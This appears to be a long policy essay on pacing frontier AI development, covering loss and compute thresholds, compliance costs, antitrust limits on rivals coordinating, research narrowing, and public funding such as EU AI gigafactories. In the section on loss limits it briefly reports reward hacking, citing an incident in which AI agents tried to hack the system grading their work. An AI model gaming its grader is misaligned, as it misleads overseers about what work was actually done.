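Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. This information would help a regulator spot a company that was gaining a lead over its competitors in private.

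The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested a stricter rule that would require a company to release a model before using it for its own AI research. Rivals could then learn from the model's outputs, which would make it much harder to build a private lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the incentives would be too perverse. One danger is that a company in a hurry to use a model would release it before making it safe.

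### What a limit on loss would leave out

A company that had reached a limit on loss could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, because loss doesn't measure those improvements. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its upgraded version (nicknamed 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points less.

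Kaplan worries most that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This stage of training can reward a model for getting a high score without doing the task properly. Amodei describes a similar problem in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents tried to hack the system that graded their work.

Such a shift would also weaken the cap's effect on competition. The leader could move the compute it had planned to use for pretraining into reinforcement learning. A follower might then match the leader's base model and still have a much worse finished product. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points more on an index, according to The Rupture Brief. That gap equals about a year of recent progress if the index is on roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's.

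Companies can also change the measured loss by altering how they train the model or format the test. Because OpenAI and Anthropic use different test texts, the same loss limit would be stricter for one than for the other. Both texts consist of code, so a company near its limit could train on less code, which would raise its loss without making the model much worse at other things. An outside evaluator with a secret test text could solve the problem of different texts but could not stop companies from training on less code.

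### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Regulators often use training compute to decide which models a law covers, because it is easier to define than capability and developers can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that line. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These rules mainly require companies to test, report and manage risks, and don't cap the size of a training run.

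A fixed compute threshold covers less as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. At the faster rates that MIRI estimates for matching an existing capability, the same tenfold drop would take seven to ten months. A regulator that wanted to keep covering the same capability would have to keep lowering the threshold.

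A threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute can miss strong models, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 already fall below it. McCandlish argues in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

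A compute threshold can even favour the leaders. If a leader with better algorithms trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a follower needs 2 × 10^26 to match it, a threshold of 10^26 would regulate the follower but not the leader. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and says the lower threshold might therefore affect it more than most other developers. But this is an informed guess, because Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures.

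Low training compute also makes international agreements harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this safeguard fails if smaller, unmonitored clusters can train dangerous models. At about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 chips, but one of 10^25 FLOP takes only 2,900, so inspectors would have to find far smaller sites. Vladimir Nesov replies to backslashN that McCandlish was talking about most of the year's models, and that the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute.

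Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who isn't sure loss is the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency. A company can get around either measure, but in different ways, so using both together with direct tests of capability would be safer than using any one of the three.

### The cost of compliance

Compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue because part of the cost is the same for every company. If lawyers, auditors and safety tests cost $10 million a year, they take up 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion and 20 per cent at one with sales of $50 million. The venture capital firm a16z makes this argument against American state laws in *who regulates ai*. It counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year and says that rules that differ from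 state to state would make it harder for startups to keep up with larger companies. The claim is plausible, but the firm invests in such startups and gives no figures for their compliance costs.

These compliance costs would hardly affect how many companies could compete at the frontier. In the earlier example of a $200 billion market, where each developer had fixed costs of $4 billion, another $100 million a year for compliance would reduce the number of companies the market could support from 20 to 19.5. Delay could matter more, because a follower's model may be out of date after a six-month wait for a licence.

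Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such exemptions matter more if compute thresholds come down. Under Denain and Wu's lowest-cost assumptions, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $120 million and one of 10^25 costs about $12 million, which many startups could afford. Cheaper hardware will bring more of them over any fixed threshold. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold only for large developers would avoid most of this problem.

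### Agreements between rivals

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to hold back better products could well violate it. The EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly covers those that limit "technical development". Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

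Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers said that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the US government sued the big car manufacturers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They had presented the agreement as cooperation on a public problem, and they settled the case by promising to end it.

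Pachocki's proposal may carry less legal risk because each company would adopt the limits individually, and a company can generally decide on its own to slow down. But if several companies publicly promised to stop at the same point, and each waited for the others, a competition authority might conclude that they had an agreement. Legislation would be safer for the companies, since competition law generally allows rivals to lobby for a law together and to obey it once it passes.

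The risk of prosecution also gives smaller developers some protection. A few leaders negotiating in private could choose a standard that suited them, for example by requiring safety tests that only they had the staff to run. A legislature or regulator could do the same under pressure from lobbyists, but smaller companies could at least object in public.

### Are the leaders protecting themselves?

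In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. It is reasonable to suspect that all of them would benefit. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to a promise that today's leaders would stay ahead.

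Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. The company also bound itself to accept embedded evaluators before anyone else had to. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Greg Brockman say that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss figures helps its competitors, and McCandlish says the same about Anthropic's compute figures.

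These sacrifices suggest that the companies' concern about safety is at least partly sincere, but they are weak evidence of what a permanent rule would do. A lower reporting threshold, for example, would burden Anthropic far less than a cap on its best models. A leading company that sincerely cares about safety could still support a badly designed rule that kept its rivals behind.

Voluntary limits can also include exceptions. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a laboratory commit to a maximum safe speed unless this would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The exception makes sense for safety, since little is gained if a reckless company takes the lead. But it could also let the leader speed up again whenever a rival it considered reckless was about to overtake it. Someone other than the leader would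 therefore have to decide which competitors were less cautious.

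## Would researchers turn to other methods?

Developers who gain little from scaling, or who face a legal limit on it, have a reason to try other methods. If returns to scaling fell while research funding held up, researchers would probably spread out over more methods, but if investors and governments also cut their budgets, most alternatives would lose funding along with scaling. As of December 2026, progress is speeding up and neither is happening, so the evidence comes from how scale came to dominate AI research and from an earlier slowdown in computer chips.

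### The hardware lottery

An idea in AI can fail for decades because nobody has a machine that runs it well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives neural networks as the main example. Researchers first described backpropagation, the standard way to train them, in the 1960s, and by 1989 they had applied it to the type of network that later transformed image recognition. But training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and the ordinary processors of the time repeatedly had to wait for data from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), built for video games, do many simple calculations at once, but researchers began using them for neural networks only in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

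In Hooker's terms, an idea wins the hardware lottery if it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules of logic, won earlier, partly because it suited LISP and Prolog, the field's favourite programming languages.

Neural networks now have the advantage, and chip companies reinforce it. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design for calculations they expect customers to need for years. Hooker's example of a possible loser is the capsule network, a design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on better-suited hardware,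 so it is hard to say how much the hardware lottery has held back the field.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing one token at a time. Chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion even if it were better in the long run. But researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are common, which helps create a market for them. AI coding agents might help too, by writing the specialised code that an unusual design needs to run well on a GPU.

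Habits within the field also favour scale. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) point out that a handful of benchmarks define the state of the art, and records on them bring prizes, jobs and grants. A larger model is often the surest way to set a record. Reviewers also ask for large experiments, which many university laboratories can't afford without a company's help.

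### How computing power and staff moved to companies

Universities used to build most of the field's large models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models. Of those in the top quarter of their time for training compute, academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent in the early 2010s but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

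The gap in everyday research was much smaller. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware behind 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. In the convergence model, a fivefold gap equals a little over a year of shared progress. In 2021, a university could therefore have run many companies' ordinary experiments, though it could not have trained their largest models.

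Academics responded partly by studying models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. In a comparison of 25 areas of machine learning, academic teams lost ground in those where abstracts mentioned computing power more often. This doesn't prove that expensive computing drove them out, because commercial interest could have brought more companies and more computing power into those areas.

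Companies also offer much higher pay. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census data on their jobs and earnings:

| | 2001 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI researchers working in industry | 48% | 68% (2019) |
| Top 1% of earners in industry, 2015 dollars | $595,000 | $1.94 million (2021) |
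| Top 1% of earners in academia, 2015 dollars | $301,000 | $392,000 (2021) |

Only a few per cent of academics leave for industry each year, but most who leave stay there. After Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, young academics moved to large, established companies more often, but moved to other companies about as often as before.

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who joined companies with academics who moved to another university. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 64 per cent fewer papers a year than would be expected from the comparison group, and obtaining more than six times as many patents. They also earned 63 per cent more. Part of the drop in papers may reflect company secrecy rather than a change in what people work on, but other researchers still can't build on unpublished results.

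These figures stop in 2021, before ChatGPT. Leading companies have since recruited economists too. According to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Alexander Imas has joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek have joined Anthropic. Korinek co-wrote the 2024 analysis of market concentration discussed earlier. All three are on leave from their universities, so they could go back fairly easily if the companies cut their research.

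### Has research become narrower?

Researchers can crowd into one method even while their field grows. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used software to sort the AI papers in a large public archive into topics. They measured how evenly papers were spread over the topics and how much the topics differed. On most versions of these measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 but levelled off from about 2017, while the number of papers grew rapidly.

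Klinger and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 papers and found that company research was less diverse than other research on every measure they used. Companies concentrated on language, image recognition, advertising and computing infrastructure. Academics did relatively more work on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers).

The evidence that companies themselves cause narrow research is weaker. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each had published. They found a statistically significant difference between companies and other organisations in only five of their 18 models. Some of the narrowest research came from MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, so researchers who left companies for elite universities might carry on with much the same work.

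The data also end in August 2020. Because the field had grown so fast, a neglected method's share of papers could shrink even while more people than ever worked on it.

### Does bigger still mean better?

Hooker later argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that training compute has become an unreliable guide to performance. The essay's main evidence is two years of results from a public leaderboard of open models. Dubach highlights two of the comparisons in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

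These comparisons understate how much scale matters because they count only parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute. Some of Llama's success came from scaling up the data instead of the model.

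The comparisons are also between newer small models and older large ones. They are consistent with Mertens and colleagues' finding that efficiency matters most below the frontier, but they don't show that a small model can beat the best large model of its own time. Amazon's Ergo, a leading open model of 2026, is about six times the size of Falcon.

In February 2026 Hooker predicted that most laboratories would not quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture" (Kahn 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen sharply, which one would not expect if scaling had stopped producing gains, even if part of the fall came from a backlog of delayed improvements. When reports spread in late 2024 that scaling had stalled, AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* called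 it premature to declare model scaling dead, and events have supported that view.

Later evidence supports Hooker's other claims better. Hooker attributes much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation and letting a model reason step by step. Anthropic's progress in 2026 with fairly small training runs supports this. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on tasks, and the two did diverge at OpenAI in early 2026.

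Varoquaux and colleagues make a similar case about performance, using results from six kinds of task, including medical imaging, object detection and text understanding. Performance on each task levels off as models get larger or slower, but any score with a maximum levels off eventually. The shape of the curve also depends on how hard the benchmark's questions are, and Fogelson and colleagues note that designers rarely choose the mix of difficulty deliberately. The results are therefore good evidence that small models are enough for some tasks, but weak evidence that large models have stopped improving.

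#### Uses that don't need a large model

The argument about neglected uses is stronger, because it doesn't depend on scaling coming to an end. Varoquaux and colleagues describe several cases in which simple methods did as well as expensive ones:

- In predicting outcomes for people with epilepsy, logistic regression, a basic statistical method, did as well as deep learning.
- A well-known study reported good results from deep learning on hospital records, but its appendices show that logistic regression did equally well.
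- A robot that can serve dishes uses a vision network with 11 million parameters, which takes up 22 megabytes.

For tables of numbers, which most businesses have in abundance, they recommend methods based on decision trees. This advice is now slightly out of date. In January 2025 a team reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a small transformer, beat tree-based methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. The result supports the use of small models, but it also suggests that transformers can work well on tables.

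Many of these applications need better estimates of uncertainty, or a way to tell causes from coincidences, more than they need compute. Faster progress in large models doesn't by itself draw researchers to such problems, and it could draw them away, since the rewards for working on large models keep growing. But a general model can now read a doctor's notes or tutor a student without anyone building a system for that task, so scaling may benefit some uses that looked neglected in 2024.

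### Which alternatives have money and results?

Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million in early 2026 to build models that keep learning while people use them. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, because changing their parameters again is slow and expensive. Adaption Labs wants to leave the main model's parameters alone and change its behaviour as it answers. One way is to keep a collection of small add-on models and choose a suitable one for each question. Another is to adjust the probabilities the model uses to pick its next word.

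Kahn describes two other new companies with related aims. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to found Core Automation, which is also interested in continual learning. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which will concentrate on reinforcement learning.

| Method | Where it stood |
|---|---|
| Continual learning without retraining | Funded, but still under investigation at Adaption Labs in February 2026 |
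| Reinforcement learning | Large gains when added to language models; Silver's company is a bet on making it central |
| Text diffusion | In May 2025 Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion roughly matched a small conventional model on coding but did worse on science questions |
| Language models combined with symbolic tools | Leading laboratories already let models write and run computer code |
| Small specialised models | Widely used in business, especially for tables of numbers |
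| Brain-like, optical and analogue chips | Research stage in 2020, when Hooker put the lead time for hardware from new materials at 10–20 years |

The methods with the strongest results are those the leading companies have added to large language models. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning need so much compute that researchers could move away from larger pretraining runs and still depend on scale. For this reason, some researchers expect general methods that use more compute to keep outperforming others.

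The more radical alternatives have far less money. Adaption Labs' $50 million is about a thousandth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, but it is a lot for a young company with an unproven method, and investors provided it during a boom.

### What happened when ordinary chips slowed down

For decades, the number of transistors engineers could fit on a chip for the same price doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. According to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, this growth has already stalled or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure.

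Thompson and Spanuth examine the consequences in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. While ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year, they became about 50 times better value in a decade. A customer who paid for a specialised chip would soon see ordinary ones catch up. Between 2008 and 2013 the improvement was only 8 per cent a year, which roughly doubles value in a decade. A specialised chip then stayed ahead for longer, so its designer needed to sell fewer of them to recover the cost:

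| Advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed when ordinary processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed when they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Thompson and Spanuth predicted that computing would split into a fast lane and a slow lane. Deep learning went into the fast lane because it has a huge market and its calculations suit specialised chips. Databases gain little from such chips. Scientists with unusual calculations are too small a market to justify making them. Thousands of small users may together need enough chips to justify it, but they have no practical way to order jointly. All of these stay on ordinary processors, which improve even more slowly once the biggest customers spend their money elsewhere.

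#### Would AI split into specialised models?

The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose a company can spend $2 million on a specialised model that performs as well as a general one with ten times its effective compute. Each customer gains $1,000 a year from it until general models catch up. With the growth rates from the convergence model, the company needs this many customers to cover the cost:

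| Effective compute of general models | Specialised model stays ahead for | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 14-fold a year | 10 months | 2,300 |
| Grows 3.92-fold a year, because spending has stopped growing | 1.7 years | 1,200 |
| Grows 1.4-fold a year, from hardware alone | 6.8 years | 290 |

Fast progress has made specialised models a risky investment. Bloomberg announced its own language model for finance in March 2023, and within months researchers found that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 beat it on several financial tests. In a slowdown, a model like Bloomberg's would have longer to pay for itself.

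The split would probably be less severe than it was for chips. A developer can start from an open general model and train it further on specialised data, which costs far less than designing a chip. The specialised model benefits from most of the progress made on the general one. The same hardware can also run many different models, which makes small markets easier to serve.

Specialised models would still serve some users poorly. A minor language may not have enough text to train a model on, and a small charity may have nobody who can tell whether a specialised model works. These users now get better models each year because companies improve general models for everybody. If the largest customers moved to specialised models, less money would go into improving general ones. But many jobs combine several skills, as when an agent reads a contract, writes a program and explains the result, so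 general models would keep a large market.

### Broader research or smaller budgets?

A plateau would make it easier for other methods to catch up. Suppose a new method is a hundredth as efficient as today's, and its developers make it five times better each year. It falls further behind while the effective compute of ordinary models grows 14-fold a year. If that growth slows to 1.4-fold, the new method catches up in 3.6 years, which is soon enough to interest an investor.

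Researchers would have other reasons to switch. Hooker writes that less reliable gains from compute make the work of computer scientists "interesting again", because cleverness matters more when money can't buy the same result. Companies' chips would also attract researchers less, so universities might keep more of the people they train, especially if the pay gap narrowed.

But the calculation assumes that people keep improving the new method at the same speed. If budget cuts reduced its progress from fivefold to twofold a year, catching up would take nearly 13 years instead of 3.6, and few investors would wait that long. Thinking Machines, which built one of the few highly parallel computers of the 1980s, went bankrupt after its initial money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran out. Massive parallelism later proved essential to neural networks.

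Cuts at the companies would also affect universities. Many academics study models that companies release, and joint teams from companies and universities have built about a fifth of large models since 2012. Akcigit and colleagues found that the rate at which young AI researchers left universities fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis but later rose above its earlier level. A slump can therefore slow the loss of staff, but universities would still need money for their experiments.

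Whether researchers turned to other methods would depend heavily on the kind of slowdown. Research would broaden most if returns to scaling fell but investors stayed, because companies would still have money and less reason to spend it on larger models. If growth in compute slowed, scaling would still work for anyone who could get the chips, so researchers would mostly look for ways to make current methods use less compute. Under a deliberate limit, companies could move staff to safety research, but a cap on capability would apply to a strong new method as much as to a larger transformer. If investors left suddenly, alternatives with no sales would be among the easiest things to cut.

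Some alternatives could survive funding cuts better than others. A university group can work on small models, uncertainty or causal reasoning with a few GPUs, and can do so more cheaply if failed companies sell theirs. Research on neural networks survived the decades when it was unfashionable largely in groups of this size. Developing a method that needs its own chip would first require tens of millions of dollars, usually from the same investors and governments that would be cutting back. Government funders could choose to support such work for longer than private investors would.

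## Could governments and funders steer development?

Governments and research funders can change the direction of innovation by changing which technologies are profitable. Economists have measured this in energy and transport, where higher fuel and carbon prices led companies to patent more clean technology. Nobody has measured a comparable effect in AI, where public budgets are small compared with private ones. While progress is speeding up, as it is in December 2026, a subsidy for other methods also has to compete with scaling when scaling is most profitable. Falling returns to scaling would make it cheaper to steer research toward other methods, provided that public funding was not cut during the slowdown.

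### Why innovation goes where it does

Economists study this question under the name "directed technical change". Companies choose the kind of research with the highest expected profit. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces behind that choice. The price effect draws research towards whatever is scarce, because scarce things sell for more. The market size effect draws it towards whatever is abundant, because improvements then have more users. Earlier work also affects the choice, because researchers who build on an advanced technology start from a higher level.

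Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, put all of this into one formula for clean and dirty energy. For a new AI method (n) and an old one (o), the ratio of expected profits from research would be:

Π_n/Π_o = (η_n/η_o) × (p_n/p_o)^(1/β) × (L_n/L_o) × (A_n/A_o)

Here η is the chance that a researcher succeeds, p is the price of what the technology produces, L is the labour that works with it, and A is its productivity, which reflects all earlier research. β is labour's share of production costs. Prices and labour themselves depend on productivity. Substituting for them, and adding a research subsidy q for the new method and a tax τ on the old one, gives approximately:

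Π_n/Π_o = (1 + q) × (1 + τ)^ε × (η_n/η_o) × (A_n/A_o)^(β(ε−1))

ε measures how readily users replace one technology with the other. If ε is above 1, the technologies are substitutes and research goes to whichever is already ahead, while below 1 they are complements and research goes to whichever is behind. Two ways of training a chatbot are probably substitutes, so the leading one tends to stay ahead. A language model and a program that checks its proofs are more like complements, because a better model makes a good checker more valuable. Funders have less need to support research on complements.

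### When would a subsidy work?

Suppose a laboratory can spend its money on a larger training run or on a new method that returns $1.20 per dollar. If the government pays half the cost of the new method, each dollar the laboratory spends on it returns $2.40.

| Return on a dollar spent on scaling | What the laboratory chooses without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | Scaling | Scaling |
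| $2.00 | Scaling | New method |
| $1.00 | New method | New method |

The subsidy changes the decision only in the middle row. In the top row, the government would have to pay more than 60 per cent of the cost to have any effect. In the bottom row, the government pays for something the laboratory would have done anyway.

University groups can't afford a frontier training run, so a grant to them doesn't have to compete with the $3.00. Funders can therefore influence academic research even while scaling is very profitable for companies.

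The example also assumes that the new approach is ready to compete, but most new approaches start far behind. Suppose the old approach has a productivity of 100 and the new one 20, and a year of research improves either by 25 per cent. That adds 25 to the old approach but only 5 to the new one. If rewards are proportional to these gains, a subsidy that doubles the reward for the new approach raises it only to 10, compared with 25 for the old one, so development continues on the old approach.

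A subsidy that multiplied the reward more than fivefold would move researchers to the new approach, which would catch up in about seven years. The government could then stop paying. If it stopped after four years, the new approach would have reached only 49, and researchers would go back to the old one. If it waited five years before starting, the old approach would have reached 305, and the subsidy would have to be three times as powerful and last 12 years.

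Falling returns would also help. If a year of research improved the old approach by 12.5 per cent instead of 25, the subsidy would need to multiply the reward by only 2.5. But the yearly improvement would have to fall to 5 per cent before the new approach could attract researchers without a subsidy.

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) reaches the same conclusions for energy. If clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, a temporary policy can redirect research permanently, and delay makes the eventual policy more expensive. If they are weaker substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. Nobody has estimated how close the substitutes are in AI, so it is unclear whether a temporary programme would be enough.

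### What energy policy achieved

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous review evidence that, in the United States from 1970 to 1994, a 10 per cent rise in energy prices led to about 3.5 per cent more patents for energy technologies in the long run. More than half of the effect came within five years.

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied car patents across 80 countries. When fuel prices rose by 10 per cent, companies filed roughly 10 per cent more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and 5 per cent fewer for combustion engines. Companies that already had more clean patents were also more likely to file new ones, as the theory predicts.

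The best evidence on a specific policy comes from the EU's carbon market. It covers only plants above a certain size, so researchers could compare similar companies inside and outside it. Those inside filed 30 per cent more low-carbon patents than they would have without it.

These results make it hard to argue that technology follows a fixed path, but they are less helpful about how to steer AI. A carbon price works because officials can measure carbon and know that they want less of it. They can measure computing power too, but a tax on it would fall equally on a model that designs medicines and one that writes advertisements. Patents are also an imperfect guide to what companies later sell.

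### Which direction should funders choose?

Some economists want tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that the long-standing goal of imitating humans leads to machines that take people's jobs and bargaining power, while tools that let people do new things keep them valuable. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo make a similar case in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019).

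Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond tested one such tool, an assistant that suggested replies, on about 5,000 customer service workers. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14 per cent, and by about a third among novices. But a better version of the same model could answer customers without the worker. Whether a tool complements people depends partly on how employers use it, which a research funder can't control.

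In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) judge innovations by their effect on the demand for labour. Korinek sets out the tests in INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*: whether an innovation complements workers, how much of the value it creates goes to them, how much demand grows when prices fall, and whether the people affected are already badly off. Driverless vehicles do poorly on the first test, while glasses that guide a less skilled worker through a complicated repair do well.

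AI that reduces the work in each task can still increase total work if demand grows enough. If AI halves the work in each legal contract but lower prices triple the number of contracts people want, lawyers have 50 per cent more work. An official who looked only at the hours saved per contract would discourage a tool that helped lawyers.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering development is more valuable where the social safety net works badly. The benefits of steering grow at first as technology devalues labour, but beyond a critical point they shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. A slowdown would postpone that point and give policies that favour workers more time to take effect. If progress keeps speeding up, that point might come before such policies have achieved much.

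In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential development, the idea of influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Funders would speed up protective technologies, such as automatic software repair, early detection of epidemics and ways to monitor AI systems, so that they are ready before the dangers they address.

A general slowdown doesn't necessarily shorten the gap between a new kind of attack and the defence against it. Suppose the attack is three years away and the defence is five. If a slowdown makes both take 50% longer, the gap grows from two years to three. It shrinks only if the defence depends less on scaling than the attack does, which is plausible for vaccine stockpiles but less so for software repair. Attackers and defenders also use the same models to find software flaws, so a funder would do better to pay for repairs than for finding more flaws.

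#### Slower adoption instead of different research

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast society should adopt a technology whose dangers it is still discovering. In the model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage is proportional to the gains in productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because it could do more harm if it turned out to be dangerous. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

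In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) doubt that taxes are enough, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each believes. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system needs a controlled trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. Such trials would be more useful in a slowdown, because at the current pace a developer may replace a model before a long trial of it ends.

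In the model in Gans (2024), *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, a regulator unsure about harm can have reason to put even more research into the potentially harmful technology, contrary to the common belief that it should spread research over several. Gans also sees advantages in rules that apply after harm occurs, especially legal liability. These rules are attractive for AI because officials don't have to predict which method will cause trouble. But they depend on courts being able to trace the harm and on the company being able to pay for it, and a very large accident could exceed what the company can pay.

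### Public computing power

The biggest public plan is the European Union's programme of AI gigafactories, large data centres that companies would build and run. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), the seven sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power, though the chips would still come from America.

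The EU's AI gigafactories have a headline budget of €30 billion, of which private investors would supply €20 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed only €1 billion, which participating countries have to match. The EU envisages another €4 billion from its next long-term budget, which governments haven't yet agreed.

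The EU and national governments would promise to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU can promise at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. For equipment costing €3 billion, the EU could commit up to €510 million, and national governments would have to add at least as much. The companies would have to raise the money for construction themselves, using these guaranteed sales to reassure lenders.

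In October the European Commission moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence that companies lacked interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last moment. Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid in mid-November, as Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

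The American equivalent is much smaller. In January 2023 a government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years and give academics computing power, data and software. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, relying partly on donations such as $30 million worth of technology from Nvidia. The pilot has supported hundreds of projects, which shows demand from researchers but not whether the pilot changed the questions they chose to study.

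| Programme or company | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, whole plan | €30 billion over several years, two-thirds of it private |
| EU gigafactories, firm EU commitment | €1 billion, plus at least as much from member states |
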